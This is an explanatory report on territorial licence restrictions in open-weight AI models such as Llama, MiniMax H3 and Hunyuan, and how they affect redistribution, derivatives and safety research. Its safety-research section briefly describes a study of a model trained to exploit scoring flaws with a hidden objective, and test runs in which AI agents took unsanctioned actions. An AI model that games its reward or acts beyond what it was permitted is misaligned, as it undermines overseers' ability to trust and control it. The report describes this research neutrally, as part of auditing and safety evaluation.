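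When Llama 3.2 came out in September 2024, the pages for its image-reading models carried the message "Downloads of this model are not accessible from the European Union (EU)", which Durner recorded in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*. Meta did not block downloads of the two text-only models.

In August 2026 Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* page still required visitors to log in, give contact details and accept the licence, and the terms still contained the EU exclusion. Meta's FAQ still applied the restriction to Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. The location block is probably still in place, though Durner's description of it is two years old.

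The block does not match the licence it supports, because Meta's licence depends on where the user is based, while the message on Hugging Face refers to where the download takes place. An engineer in an American company's Berlin office would be blocked there despite having the right to use the model, while a Parisian on holiday in Tokyo would not be blocked but has no right to use it. Hugging Face also gives access only to individual users, not to organisations, so each engineer has to apply separately even though the company holds the licence.

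The gate gives Meta a record of who accepted its terms, which would help in a claim for breach of contract. But Meta also distributes Llama through Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, each of which would need its own check to keep EU developers out.

A location check would suit H3 better because MiniMax's licence depends on where people use the model, but there is no sign that MiniMax added one. Comfy, MiniMax's only official reseller of commercial licences, wrote on its blog in August that "anyone can download H3", without mentioning the exclusions. Comfy's *MiniMax H3 is here* still advertised the open weights in November.

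MiniMax may have had a practical reason for leaving the page open. Judging by its name, Hugging Face's setting blocks only the EU, so MiniMax would have needed another way to block downloads from the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea. It could still have used the ordinary gate to make every user accept the licence before downloading.

Hugging Face is an American company, and a user named Shinku asked on H3's page how it could host a model whose licence excludes the United States. Another user linked to MiniMax's Q&A, which explains the exclusions but doesn't address Hugging Face's position. MiniMax could hardly object to Hugging Face storing the files, since it uploaded them itself, but choosing an American host makes the restriction look less serious.

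### How copies spread

A block on Meta's page applies only to people who request the files there. Anyone who uploads a copy elsewhere decides whether to restrict the new page. By January 2025, for example, mylesgoose's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision Instruct* included code that loaded one of the restricted models from mylesgoose's own account. Such a copy does not necessarily break Meta's licence, which lets licensees pass the model on if they include the terms.

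Most people who copy weights probably do it for compatibility rather than to defeat a territorial restriction. Fitting a model on a cheaper graphics card or using it with different software usually requires new files. ComfyUI added support for MiniMax's H3 on 3 August 2026, the day MiniMax published the weights, and ComfyUI's makers offered repackaged files that same day, some compressed, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Open Weights Land With Native ComfyUI Support* (2026). Comfy's *MiniMax H3* page lists ten versions of the main video-generating part alone. Comfy had earlier repackaged Tencent's HunyuanVideo, which also excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea. An account behind ComfyUI, comfyanonymous, was still updating that copy in 2025.

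Within days of the release, cusiman had duplicated all 385 gigabytes of Comfy's copy under a personal account as *MiniMax-H3*. Later that month, musafa901 posted another version, *MiniMax H3 Comfy 20260816*. On 30 August, a server outside Hugging Face updated its mirror of Comfy's *MiniMax H3* from a copy on ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site. The mirror and the ModelScope copy would both have remained online if Hugging Face had deleted every H3 page that day.

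nanguoyu's *MiniMax-H3-minirun* rearranges H3 for an app that runs large models on Macs and iPhones from an external drive. The package combines files from MiniMax and four other accounts, including one user's compressed version of the main model. A new location check on MiniMax's page would not affect anyone who downloaded this package, because it already contains all the parts.

People who post copies differ in how much they tell users about the licence. nanguoyu reproduces it in full and warns that it contains a territorial restriction. Comfy's page labels the files with the name of MiniMax's licence but does not list the excluded places, so users would have to open the licence to find them. The uploader of another bundle, *MiniMax H3 ref2va + VBVR subset*, deliberately left out a licence file and told users to check the pages the files came from. That advice is correct, but some users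 surely won't visit several pages to follow it.

Hugging Face seems to have done little about these copies beyond labelling them. Its page for cusiman's duplicate names the original and the licence, so a careful user can trace the terms. There appears to be no public report of the site removing a copy of H3 or Llama over a territorial restriction. It also seems to leave decisions about gated models to their developers. In *Systematic rejection for Llama models access*, a forum thread about repeated refusals by Meta, one participant said Hugging Face does not intervene because approval is up to the model's author.

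MiniMax would have an awkward case if it asked for a copy of H3 to be removed. Its licence allows people to redistribute the model if they attach a specified notice. That permission covers only the places where the licence applies, so MiniMax could argue that a page open to the whole world exceeds it. But MiniMax's own page and its official reseller's page are apparently open to the whole world too.

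### Who stays away

The restrictions probably deter established companies and some careful individuals, but do little to stop a hobbyist who doesn't mind breaking the licence. The evidence for this is mostly a handful of comments, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

Some of the comments come from people who wanted to comply. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on Comfy's forum, Arunderan wrote from the EU after noticing that ComfyUI offered Tencent's video model by default. Arunderan had read the licence and asked whether it was safe to publish or sell videos made with the model, or better to avoid it. Arunderan hesitated partly because of an unconfirmed rumour that a well-known video creator had taken down a Hunyuan video over the licence.

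In a discussion on MiniMax's page, one user predicted that only companies would comply with the licence. A question in the same discussion suggests that some individuals would too. MiniMax's application form has a mandatory field for the applicant's company, and one person asked what a hobbyist without a company should enter so that the permission would be valid for them as an individual.

Meta's block drew complaints from at least a few people who could not get the files, even though copies existed elsewhere. In *Request for Compliance with EU Regulations*, molbal asked Meta to open the Llama 3.2 vision models to EU residents, arguing that vision models do not in themselves conflict with EU rules. Hugging Face's list of discussions about the same model includes one titled "Usage for *research* purposes in EU".

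None of this shows what share of users comply. People who ask about a licence in public already care about it, while those who ignore it have little reason to post. Companies rarely announce which models they have decided against, and no university appears to have published a policy on these clauses. It is reasonable to infer that companies comply more than hobbyists, because they sell products under their own names and their customers or investors may ask where a model came from.

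The download figures are large, but they don't show how many people have downloaded H3. Comfy's H3 page showed 10,365,210 downloads on 13 August, ten days after the release. By the end of the month the total through Comfy was close to 20 million, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Comfy Is Now the Official Reseller of MiniMax H3 Commercial Licenses* (2026). Comfy advertises a little over 4 million users, so even if all of them had downloaded H3, they would have averaged about five downloads each. One installation needs several files, which may count separately, and automated systems can download the same file repeatedly.

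More importantly, the figures are not broken down by country. If Hugging Face published the share of H3 downloads from the four excluded markets, researchers could compare it with the share for an unrestricted video model released around the same time. A much lower share for H3 would suggest the licence deters people. The comparison would still miss copies on other sites, and it would not show which companies downloaded a model to look at it and then decided not to use it.

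*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, is the closest existing measurement of developers' decisions. It collected 68 cases in which companies delayed or withheld a release in either place, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. It found greater barriers for images, audio and live video than for text, which is consistent with Meta's and MiniMax's choices. It does not measure how many people went without the withheld releases.

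### Government export controls

Unlike a private licence, an export control applies without anyone's agreement and carries penalties. In the United States, a wilful breach is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, as Cody (2026) recounts in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*.

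Anthropic could comply at once because it hosted the models. MiniMax cannot do the same for copies of H3 that have already been downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". Before publication, the obvious target for controls is the developer.

China's draft export list of 16 October would require companies to register before exporting any of 23 added AI technologies, according to Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*. Large models meet the threshold if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, have more than 2 trillion parameters or rank in the global top ten for capability. The draft rules do not cover hosted access, which the American order treated as an export.

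A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Jiemian News' *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) repeated the statement, which did not specify which models. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. Even if H3 is among the models, a user in Seoul still needs MiniMax's permission, because clearance to export a model does not change its licence.

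## Effects on fine-tuning and derivative models

A model derived from a restricted one usually inherits the territorial restriction, however many people have modified it. If copyright protects the original weights, the restriction binds even people who have never seen the licence. If copyright doesn't protect them, the restriction lapses as soon as someone receives the model without agreeing to the terms.

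### What counts as a derivative

Tencent's definition of a derivative covers models trained to imitate Hunyuan Image 3.0, and it also covers derivatives of derivatives. A small model distilled from a fine-tuned copy of Hunyuan is therefore a derivative, and so is anything made from that small model.

Anyone who distributes a derivative must meet the same conditions as for the original, and must also mark the files they changed.

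The Hunyuan licence's definition of a derivative model is broader than any right Tencent is likely to have. A model trained only on pictures generated by Hunyuan contains none of Hunyuan's weights, and Tencent claims no rights in the pictures. The person who generated them may have agreed to Tencent's terms, but someone who later downloads the new model may not have. A fine-tuned copy, however, still contains Hunyuan's weights in altered form, so any copyright in the weights would cover the copy.

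### The ban on improving other models

Clause 5(b) forbids using Hunyuan or its outputs to improve any AI model except Hunyuan and its derivatives. The exception seems to allow distillation, because the licence defines a model trained to perform like Hunyuan as a derivative. The new model then has the same territorial restriction.

The ban appears to be stricter on models that don't imitate Hunyuan than on models that do. Suppose a company in Singapore generates 50,000 pictures with Hunyuan and uses them to train a detector of AI-generated images. Clause 5(b) prohibits this training because the detector doesn't make pictures and so isn't a derivative. But the company could apparently use the same pictures to train an image generator that imitates Hunyuan, as long as it kept the generator out of the EU, the UK and South Korea.

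The company also takes a risk if it adds the pictures to the training data of a generator it already sells. If it wants the generator to perform more like Hunyuan, the whole generator arguably becomes a derivative that the company may no longer sell in Munich. If it only wants better pictures of horses, the generator probably remains a separate model, but the training breaches clause 5(b). A company with European customers would do best to keep Hunyuan's pictures out of its training data, which requires recording where each picture came from.

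Meta's terms are looser. The Llama 4 licence allows people to train other models on Llama 4's outputs, but any such model they distribute must have a name that begins with "Llama".

### Adapters shared without the base model

A low-rank adapter contains only the correction *BA*, and the user has to get the base weights *W* separately, so an adapter for Hunyuan need not contain any of Tencent's weights. Tencent's definition of a derivative probably still covers it, as a modification of the model or a work based on it. If so, a developer in Brazil who has accepted the licence would breach it by sending the adapter to someone in Seoul.

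A copyright claim over the adapter alone would be weaker. In *Galoob v. Nintendo* (1992), an American appeals court held that a device which altered Nintendo games during play did not create a derivative work. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the same court found that a disc of new levels for Duke Nukem 3D probably infringed the game's copyright. The level files contained none of the game's artwork, but they described sequels to its story. An adapter also works only with the original model, but it contains no story, so it seems closer to the device in *Galoob*.

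Whether an adapter on its own counts as a derivative matters more to its maker than to its user. Someone in Seoul can't run the adapter without copying Hunyuan's weights there, which the licence does not allow. If the maker instead merges the adapter into the base weights and publishes the result, *W* + *BA*, as one file, that file contains Tencent's weights and is clearly a derivative.

### From Brazil to Seoul

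Tencent published the language model Hunyuan-7B in July 2025, with its base weights and training code, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* page. Its licence has the same title as the Hunyuan Image 3.0 licence and may have the same terms.

A developer in Recife may fine-tune Tencent's base model on Brazilian contracts because Brazil is in the permitted territory, and she owns her changes. She may publish the result for others in the territory if she meets Tencent's conditions and binds recipients to its use restrictions. She cannot give anyone permission to use the model in Seoul or Lisbon, which are outside the territory.

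A hobbyist in Vancouver then merges her model with another fine-tuned version of Hunyuan-7B by averaging their weights. If *w* is one of Tencent's original weights, and the two rounds of fine-tuning changed it by *a* and *b*, the merged weight is:

½(*w* + *a*) + ½(*w* + *b*) = *w* + ½(*a* + *b*)

The new number is Tencent's original number plus the average of the two changes. The hobbyist then compresses the model from 16 bits per weight to 4, which shrinks it from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5. This rounds the numbers, but the model is still a modified version of Hunyuan.

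A hobbyist posts a model derived from Tencent's weights with an Apache 2.0 label and leaves out Tencent's licence. He is entitled to share the model within the licensed territory on Tencent's conditions, and to license his own contribution as he likes. But Apache 2.0 grants worldwide rights, and he has no worldwide rights in Tencent's weights to grant.

A start-up in Seoul finds the merged model, reads the label and builds a product that helps Korean exporters understand Brazilian contracts. It has no permission from Tencent to use the model in South Korea, and can't give its customers permission either. It may license only what it made itself, such as its own code.

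If copyright protects the weights, the start-up could face a court order even though it relied on the label in good faith. It would also struggle to recover its losses from the hobbyist, because Apache 2.0 disclaims any warranty that the licensor holds the necessary rights. It could have avoided the problem by opening the model's configuration file, which usually names the original architecture.

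### Studies of changing licences

Models built on other modified models are fairly common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributed 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face to models that had gone through two or more rounds of changes. It also found that licences with acceptable use policies were replacing more open ones, as measured by downloads. Both Meta and Tencent put territorial restrictions in such policies.

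Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected metadata on 1.86 million models for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* and compared licence labels across 320,065 pairs of a model and its derivative. The labels differed in 14.98% of pairs, and the changes mostly ran from restrictive licences to more permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires people to pass on its terms, but when a derivative's label changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT. Some licences let people choose new terms for a derivative, so a changed label does not prove a breach, but Gemma's requirement makes many of these changes suspicious.

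Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, checked whether applications' licences were compatible with those of the models they used. They gathered metadata on 1.6 million models, selected 9,112 with more than 20 likes, and searched GitHub for Python code that loaded them. The licences were incompatible in 128,568 of 362,424 links between models and applications (35.5%). Most of these conflicts involved a model under an AI-specific licence and an application under a permissive one. Only 0.4% of applications that used models with AI-specific licences kept a licence of that type.

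The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the compatibility rules used. Two other sets of rules, which cover AI-specific terms less fully, gave rates of 1.1% and 3.2%. The 35.5% figure probably overstates the number of real breaches. A GitHub project may contain only a line of code that downloads Llama, in which case its MIT licence covers the project's own code, not Meta's weights.

A later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset, a model and an application. It looked more closely at the 28,724 chains in which all three had MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD labels. Of the 4,077 models in those chains, 95.8% lacked the full text of their licence. Even when a model had the required text and copyright notice, only 5.75% of applications preserved the notice. People who leave out a licence as short as MIT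 seem unlikely to pass on Tencent's much longer agreement.

None of these studies measured territorial terms. Laufer and his co-authors included Llama 3.2's licence among the most common ones, but that label covers both the text-only models, which Meta allows in the EU, and the image-reading models, which it doesn't. Jewitt's 2025 study grouped all AI-specific licences together. The 2026 audit included only permissive labels and assumed they were accurate, so it would have counted the hobbyist's merged model as an ordinary Apache model.

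The findings make it likely that many territorial restrictions go unmentioned when people modify and repost models, but they don't show how many. A researcher could find out by listing the derivatives of Hunyuan and H3 on Hugging Face and checking each page for the original terms.

### South Korea's dependence on Qwen

South Korea has the most detailed figures on what developers in an excluded territory build on. Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, studied 7,939 derivative language models that 1,993 Korean accounts had published on Hugging Face. His report for the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea came out on 16 October 2026, according to the ZDNet Korea article *국내 AI 파생 모델 절반이 중국산…알리바바 '큐원'에 편중* (이, 2026).

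Korean accounts published 1,845 derivative models between January and August 2026. Chinese models were the base for 49.3% of them, American models for 35.9% and Korean models for 14.9%. The Chinese share was 1.2% in 2023, 7.2% in 2024 and 22.0% in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen was the base for 864 models, or 46.8% of the 2026 total.

These figures show dependence on Chinese models, but not harm from territorial restrictions. Qwen does not appear to exclude South Korea. DeepSeek's models, which also have no known exclusion, were the base for another 19 models. All other Chinese developers, including Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax, account for about 27 models, or 1.5%, and some of those may also be based on unrestricted models.

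The exclusions might have kept that number low by deterring Korean developers, but DeepSeek's 19 models suggest Qwen would have dominated anyway. Lee (2026), in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, attributes Qwen's popularity to low costs, a wide range of sizes, support for 119 languages and the many tools that already work with it.

The count also omits the models that most often have exclusions. Choi studied language models, so derivatives of H3 or Hunyuan Image 3.0 would not appear. Baidu released Ernie 5.5 Flash Base in November, after the study period ended.

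Publishing a model is also different from using one in a business. 김 notes that none of the 102 small and medium-sized companies in Choi's survey reported using Chinese AI services. Yet *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026) cites an official who said Qwen and DeepSeek were the main choice for services with heavy traffic. Some companies may not know which model their software contains, and the survey's question about Chinese services may not have made them think of a Qwen derivative on a Korean server.

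### Checking, switching and local languages

The most widespread burden is checking the licence of every version. Kim Hyun-ju, an official at the software association KOSA, suggested that buyers of AI products have the base model and its licence written into the contract. To do this, a company that uses derivatives has to trace each one back to its original model.

An industry official warned in Lee's article that sudden licence changes could disrupt companies that had built services on Chinese models. The risk mainly concerns future versions, because Apache 2.0 is perpetual and irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms. If Alibaba excluded South Korea from its next Qwen model, Korean companies could keep using the versions they already had under Apache 2.0 but would miss later improvements.

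Developers who change the base model lose some of their work. They can reuse their training examples, but an adapter consists of corrections to one model's weights, so it is useless on another. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on 300 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the European Commission's formula. One Nvidia H100 chip could do that in about eight hours. For a small company, repeating its tests and correcting new mistakes would probably cost more than the computing.

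Teaching a model a language thoroughly takes far more compute. 钛媒体's *免费的代价* describes humain-m3, an Arabic model that MiniMax made for the Saudi company HUMAIN by training its own M3 model on more than a trillion additional Arabic tokens. M3 uses 23 billion of its weights for each token, so the extra training took at least 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 11,000 times as much as the small fine-tune. HUMAIN reported an average score of 89.37% on seven tests of Arabic, and first place on five of them.

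A Korean team could not legally train Ernie 5.5 Flash Base further in Seoul, although Baidu released the model for that purpose. The team could work in Osaka, but most potential users of a Korean model live in South Korea, where the licence bars both the model and its outputs. A place-based restriction therefore most harms languages whose speakers live mainly in the excluded territory, such as Korean, Polish and Finnish. A French model could still serve users in Quebec, Switzerland and much of West Africa.

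Local-language derivatives may also be harder to replace than English ones. Laufer et al. found that derivatives usually list fewer languages than their parents and drift strongly towards English.

### Substitutes in South Korea and Europe

Korean developers already have several domestic base models. LG's Exaone was the base for 171 of the new models in Choi's count, and Kakao's Kanana for 49. The government has spent about 200 billion won ($151 million) on a programme to develop Korean alternatives, according to Moon. LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage remain in it. The programme dropped Naver Cloud for using parts of Qwen, so even a project meant to replace Chinese components had trouble avoiding them.

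The programme's latest models are too large for many of the companies that use Qwen. Kim put them at 250 to 750 billion weights, which would take up 125 to 375 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. He called for smaller models as well. Choi said Korean models also need licences for commercial use, a range of sizes, and tools and examples for fine-tuning. Motif Technologies, which the programme eliminated in August, plans to release a substitute for Chinese models in early 2027.

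The French company Mistral released its Ministral 3 models, which have 3, 8 and 14 billion weights, under Apache 2.0 in December 2025. EuroLLM-9B, from a group of European universities and companies, has the same licence and covers all 24 official EU languages. These models are small enough for a company to fine-tune cheaply.

Developers in either place can also switch to a Chinese model without a territorial restriction. Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence in August 2026 and reported that it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a general index of AI ability. The finished version of Tencent's Hy3 and Baidu's Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview are under Apache 2.0. For most work with text, then, the exclusions give developers somewhat less choice and some extra checking to do, but probably take away little capability. Switching to another Chinese model does not reduce the dependence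 that worries Korean officials.

Image and video models are harder to replace. FLUX.1-dev, a strong image model from the German company Black Forest Labs, had more direct derivatives than any other model in Laufer's data. A studio that switched to it could use many existing adapters, but would need a paid licence for commercial use. H3 was the first open-weight model to top an AI video ranking. So in August at least, a studio in Berlin or Seoul that wanted to fine-tune a video model on its own characters had no equally good open-weight substitute.

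## Effects on independent evaluation and safety research

Researchers who want to know whether H3 is safe have to test H3 itself, whereas a company that can't use it can build its product on another model. Researchers can run some tests through a hosted service, which MiniMax sells even in the four excluded markets. Other tests require the weights, so researchers in those markets have to get permission, work abroad or study a different model.

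### Which research needs the weights

Researchers don't need a model's weights to run behavioural tests, in which they give the model tasks or questions and judge its outputs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI could include the closed models even though their developers had not published the weights. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

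Testing a model through a hosted service measures the service's filters along with the model. MiniMax's H3 service has content controls that a local copy lacks, and it includes components that MiniMax left out of the download. If a researcher in Berlin asks the service to imitate a real politician and it refuses, the researcher still doesn't know whether someone with the downloaded weights could make the imitation.

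Other researchers study a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how much access to a model's internals helps. They trained a language model to exploit supposed flaws in the automated scoring of its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes because the scoring was said to favour it. Four teams then tried to identify the model's hidden objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth had neither and could only send requests and read the answers, and it failed. Because it lacked both, the experiment can't show how much the weights alone contributed.

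Because anyone with the weights can retrain a model, researchers also test whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning. One safeguard is leaving dangerous material out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights after removing texts relevant to biological weapons. The models remained weak on the subject even after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text. But a study of open-weight protein models, published by the AI Security Institute in October 2026, found the same kind of filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Ordinary hosted services don't permit this research, and the hosts that do sell fine-tuning decide which data to accept.

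Repeating a test requires the same model each time, and a hosted model can differ from the published one without notice. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) statistically compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from Meta's own weights, and found detectable differences in 11 of the services. Such differences might arise, for instance, because a host compresses the weights to save money. A researcher who had tested one of those 11 would have reported results for something other than the model Meta released, and would have needed the weights to find out.

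Developers also use weights to make safety filters. Llama Guard 4, which labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, is a cut-down version of Llama 4 Scout. According to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta removed the 16 specialised parts that Scout switches between in certain layers, kept the part it always uses, and trained the result on examples of safe and unsafe content. In Meta's tests on conversations with several images, the filter caught 61% of unsafe answers, 20 percentage points more than its predecessor, and wrongly flagged 9% of safe ones. Someone without the weights could train a separate filter on a hosted model's outputs, if that model's terms allowed it.

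| Research task | Is hosted access enough? | What the weights add |
|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour | Usually | Results without the host's filters |
| Studying activations | No, unless the host exposes them | The intermediate numbers, and the ability to alter them |
| Testing whether safeguards survive fine-tuning | Only where the host sells fine-tuning, and within its limits | Free choice of data and method |
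| Repeating a test on a fixed version | Not reliably | A file that stays the same |
| Training a filter | Partly, using outputs | The option of turning the model itself into a filter |

### What the licences allow a laboratory to do

Tencent's terms bar a laboratory in London from running Hunyuan Image 3.0. The laboratory could send researchers to Singapore to run the model, but clause 5(c) would stop them from displaying the pictures in London afterwards. This seriously limits research into image models, because the pictures are the evidence. A paper could describe a failure in words, but reviewers could not see whether the picture was as harmful as described.

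The clause also covers "results" of the model, a word that Tencent does not define. It appears next to "Output", so it probably means whatever the model produces. But it could be read more broadly to include a table showing how often Hunyuan refused harmful requests, and a cautious university lawyer might advise against publishing one.

Tencent's acceptable use policy forbids some research even in countries where the licence allows use of the model, such as Singapore. It bars everyone from using the model to "override or circumvent the safety guardrails and safeguards" that Tencent has put in place, with no exception for research. Asking Hunyuan for a harmful picture in plain words and recording its refusal probably does not count as circumvention. Fine-tuning the model to see whether it stops refusing almost certainly does, and this is the kind of research that most needs access to the weights.

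Meta similarly bans circumventing safety measures in Llama 4, also without a research exception, but it considers researchers' requests for exceptions case by case. The London laboratory may otherwise use Llama 4, because Meta excludes only the EU. A researcher living in Paris would have to ask before running the model for a private project, and a public university there would have to ask whether the exclusion applies to it.

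H3's licence creates a different problem for safety work. Atlas Cloud reports that clause V.5 requires licensees to build, test and periodically review safeguards against abuse, while V.3 bars them from using H3 or its outputs to improve any other AI model. A company in Tokyo that wanted to detect abusive H3 videos would naturally train a detector on H3 videos. V.3 seems to forbid that training, even though V.5 seems to call for such a detector.

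A user asked MiniMax whether people in excluded territories "need a formal license just to post research outputs". By 4 August, the day after H3's release, the only reply addressed the user's other question, about why the application form was on an outside website. People in those territories apparently do need a licence under the wording of clause V.4, because posting a video displays it.

MiniMax's licence for its language model M2.7 has clearer terms for research than its H3 licence. It lets academic institutions and researchers use and modify the model free of charge for non-commercial research (MiniMax, 2026). It contains no territorial restriction, and its list of prohibited uses does not mention circumventing safeguards. A researcher in Seoul may therefore fine-tune M2.7 to test its refusals, but may not download H3 for any kind of testing. Legal rights to study software or mine data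 might override some of H3's terms, though how those rights apply to weights is unsettled.

### Llama Guard and developers in the EU

Meta's EU exclusion also applies to some of its safety tools. The licence and acceptable use policy printed in Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* exclude individuals and companies in the EU from all the multimodal models in Llama 3.2, which include this filter because it reads images as well as text. Meta confirms this by restating the exclusion in the getting-started instructions on the filter's page in Microsoft's Azure catalogue.

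The EU exclusion very probably applies to Llama Guard 4 too. Meta calls the filter "natively multimodal" and releases it under the Llama 4 licence, which incorporates the policy containing the exclusion. The filter's own page reprints the licence, but the exclusion does not appear there. The clause covers "any multimodal models included in Llama 4", and Meta describes Llama Guard 4 as acting as a language model itself. Both points count against the argument that the exclusion concerns only Meta's main models.

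Suppose a developer in Milan builds a shopping assistant on a French model that processes customers' photographs. She has no right to download either of Meta's image-capable filters to check the assistant's answers, even though her assistant contains nothing else from Meta. A competitor in Chicago may put Llama Guard 4 in its own assistant and sell it to customers in Milan. She may still use Meta's text-only filters, including Llama Guard 3 1B, but they can't process photographs.

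She could instead use a filter from NVIDIA, the chipmaker, that checks prompts, responses and optionally an image. NVIDIA's *nemotron-3-content-safety* lists it for deployment worldwide. NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* gives the same listing for a hosted version of Meta's filter. She would not have to download the hosted version, but using it might not fall under Meta's exception for end users. NVIDIA's page also refers to the Llama 4 licence, so the worldwide listing does not settle whether she may use it.

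The exclusion also makes the filters harder to check and improve. On one Meta test, Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 91.6% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 1.6% of safe ones. The figures Meta later published for Llama Guard 4 imply that the older filter caught about a third of unsafe answers to prompts with a single image. The two tests used different examples, which may account for the gap, but a private research company in the EU can't run the filter to find out which figure is closer to what a developer's customers will see.

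Llama Guard 4 is also weaker outside English. In Meta's tests it caught 69% of unsafe answers in English, but an average of 43% in seven other languages, including French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Companies in the EU have good reason to fine-tune the filter on these five languages, but the licence gives them no right to do so.

### What public bodies can demand

The European Commission can require access to a model, while an independent researcher can only request it. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the documents the office has obtained are insufficient. The office may also evaluate models that pose systemic risks to investigate those risks.

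*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission may inspect and change the state of the system while using the model, and may require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. A provider that refuses access risks a fine.

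For a model without systemic risk, the AI Office can order access only to assess the provider's compliance, and the provider's duties mostly concern documentation, copyright and training data. So the Office probably could not order access just to find out how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards.

The power also applies only to providers. MiniMax is one for H3, and Meta probably is one for Llama 4. If Tencent has kept Hunyuan Image 3.0 off the EU market, it is not a provider there, and the Commission cannot demand anything from it. A company that built Hunyuan into a product for the EU could become the provider instead, but it would have only the published file to hand over. The most effective exclusion therefore limits the access of public evaluators as well as independent researchers. The Commission could download Hunyuan from Hugging Face like anyone else, but it would not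 get Tencent's internal tests or unreleased versions.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, usually after an open call, and must consider their ownership, funding and recent contracts with providers. A university laboratory can't use this power to pursue its own questions. Appointed experts must keep sensitive information confidential, so an evaluation might never lead to a public paper.

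The AI Office also has few people for the work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, as cited in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). There is no public sign yet of an evaluation under Article 92.

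Britain relies on agreements with AI developers. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and the institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Such agreements can produce important findings. In 122 test runs in July 2026, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system but has not ruled out legislation.

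To run Hunyuan or H3 in London, AISI would need an agreement with Tencent or MiniMax, and neither company has announced one. Without one, it could still test H3 through MiniMax's hosted service. South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in 2024 within a state research institute, would also need the developers' permission to run either model in Korea, and it has no power like the Commission's to demand weights.

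Japan might be able to help, because neither Tencent nor MiniMax excludes it and its government belongs to an international network on AI evaluation with the EU, the United States, the UK and South Korea. A Japanese institute could run the models in Japan and share its conclusions, but both licences would bar it from showing colleagues in London or Seoul the pictures and videos behind those conclusions.

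### The missing measurements

Nobody appears to have measured how much safety research the restrictions have prevented. No published study compares the affiliations of authors who test restricted and unrestricted models, or counts the papers that left out a model because of its territorial terms. Abandoned projects are even harder to find, because researchers rarely write about them.

A few people have reported running into Meta's restriction, though not in safety research. In *Question about llama models and restrictions*, Fer wanted to enter the KDD Cup, a data-science competition whose rules required Llama 3.2's multimodal models. According to the download page, these were not available in Europe, so Fer asked the organisers whether Europeans could take part. In *Systematic rejection for Llama models access*, a user switched to a Qwen model to finish a course after Meta refused them access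 within 30 seconds. It isn't certain that the user's location caused the refusal.

Llama 3.2 is a good test case for measuring the effect, because Meta released image-reading and text-only models on the same day and excluded the EU only from the image-reading ones. A study could collect papers that ran either kind and calculate, for each kind, the share with an author based in the EU. Researchers in the EU may be less interested in image-reading models anyway, so the study would need the same two shares for a model family without the exclusion, such as Alibaba's Qwen models from around the same time.

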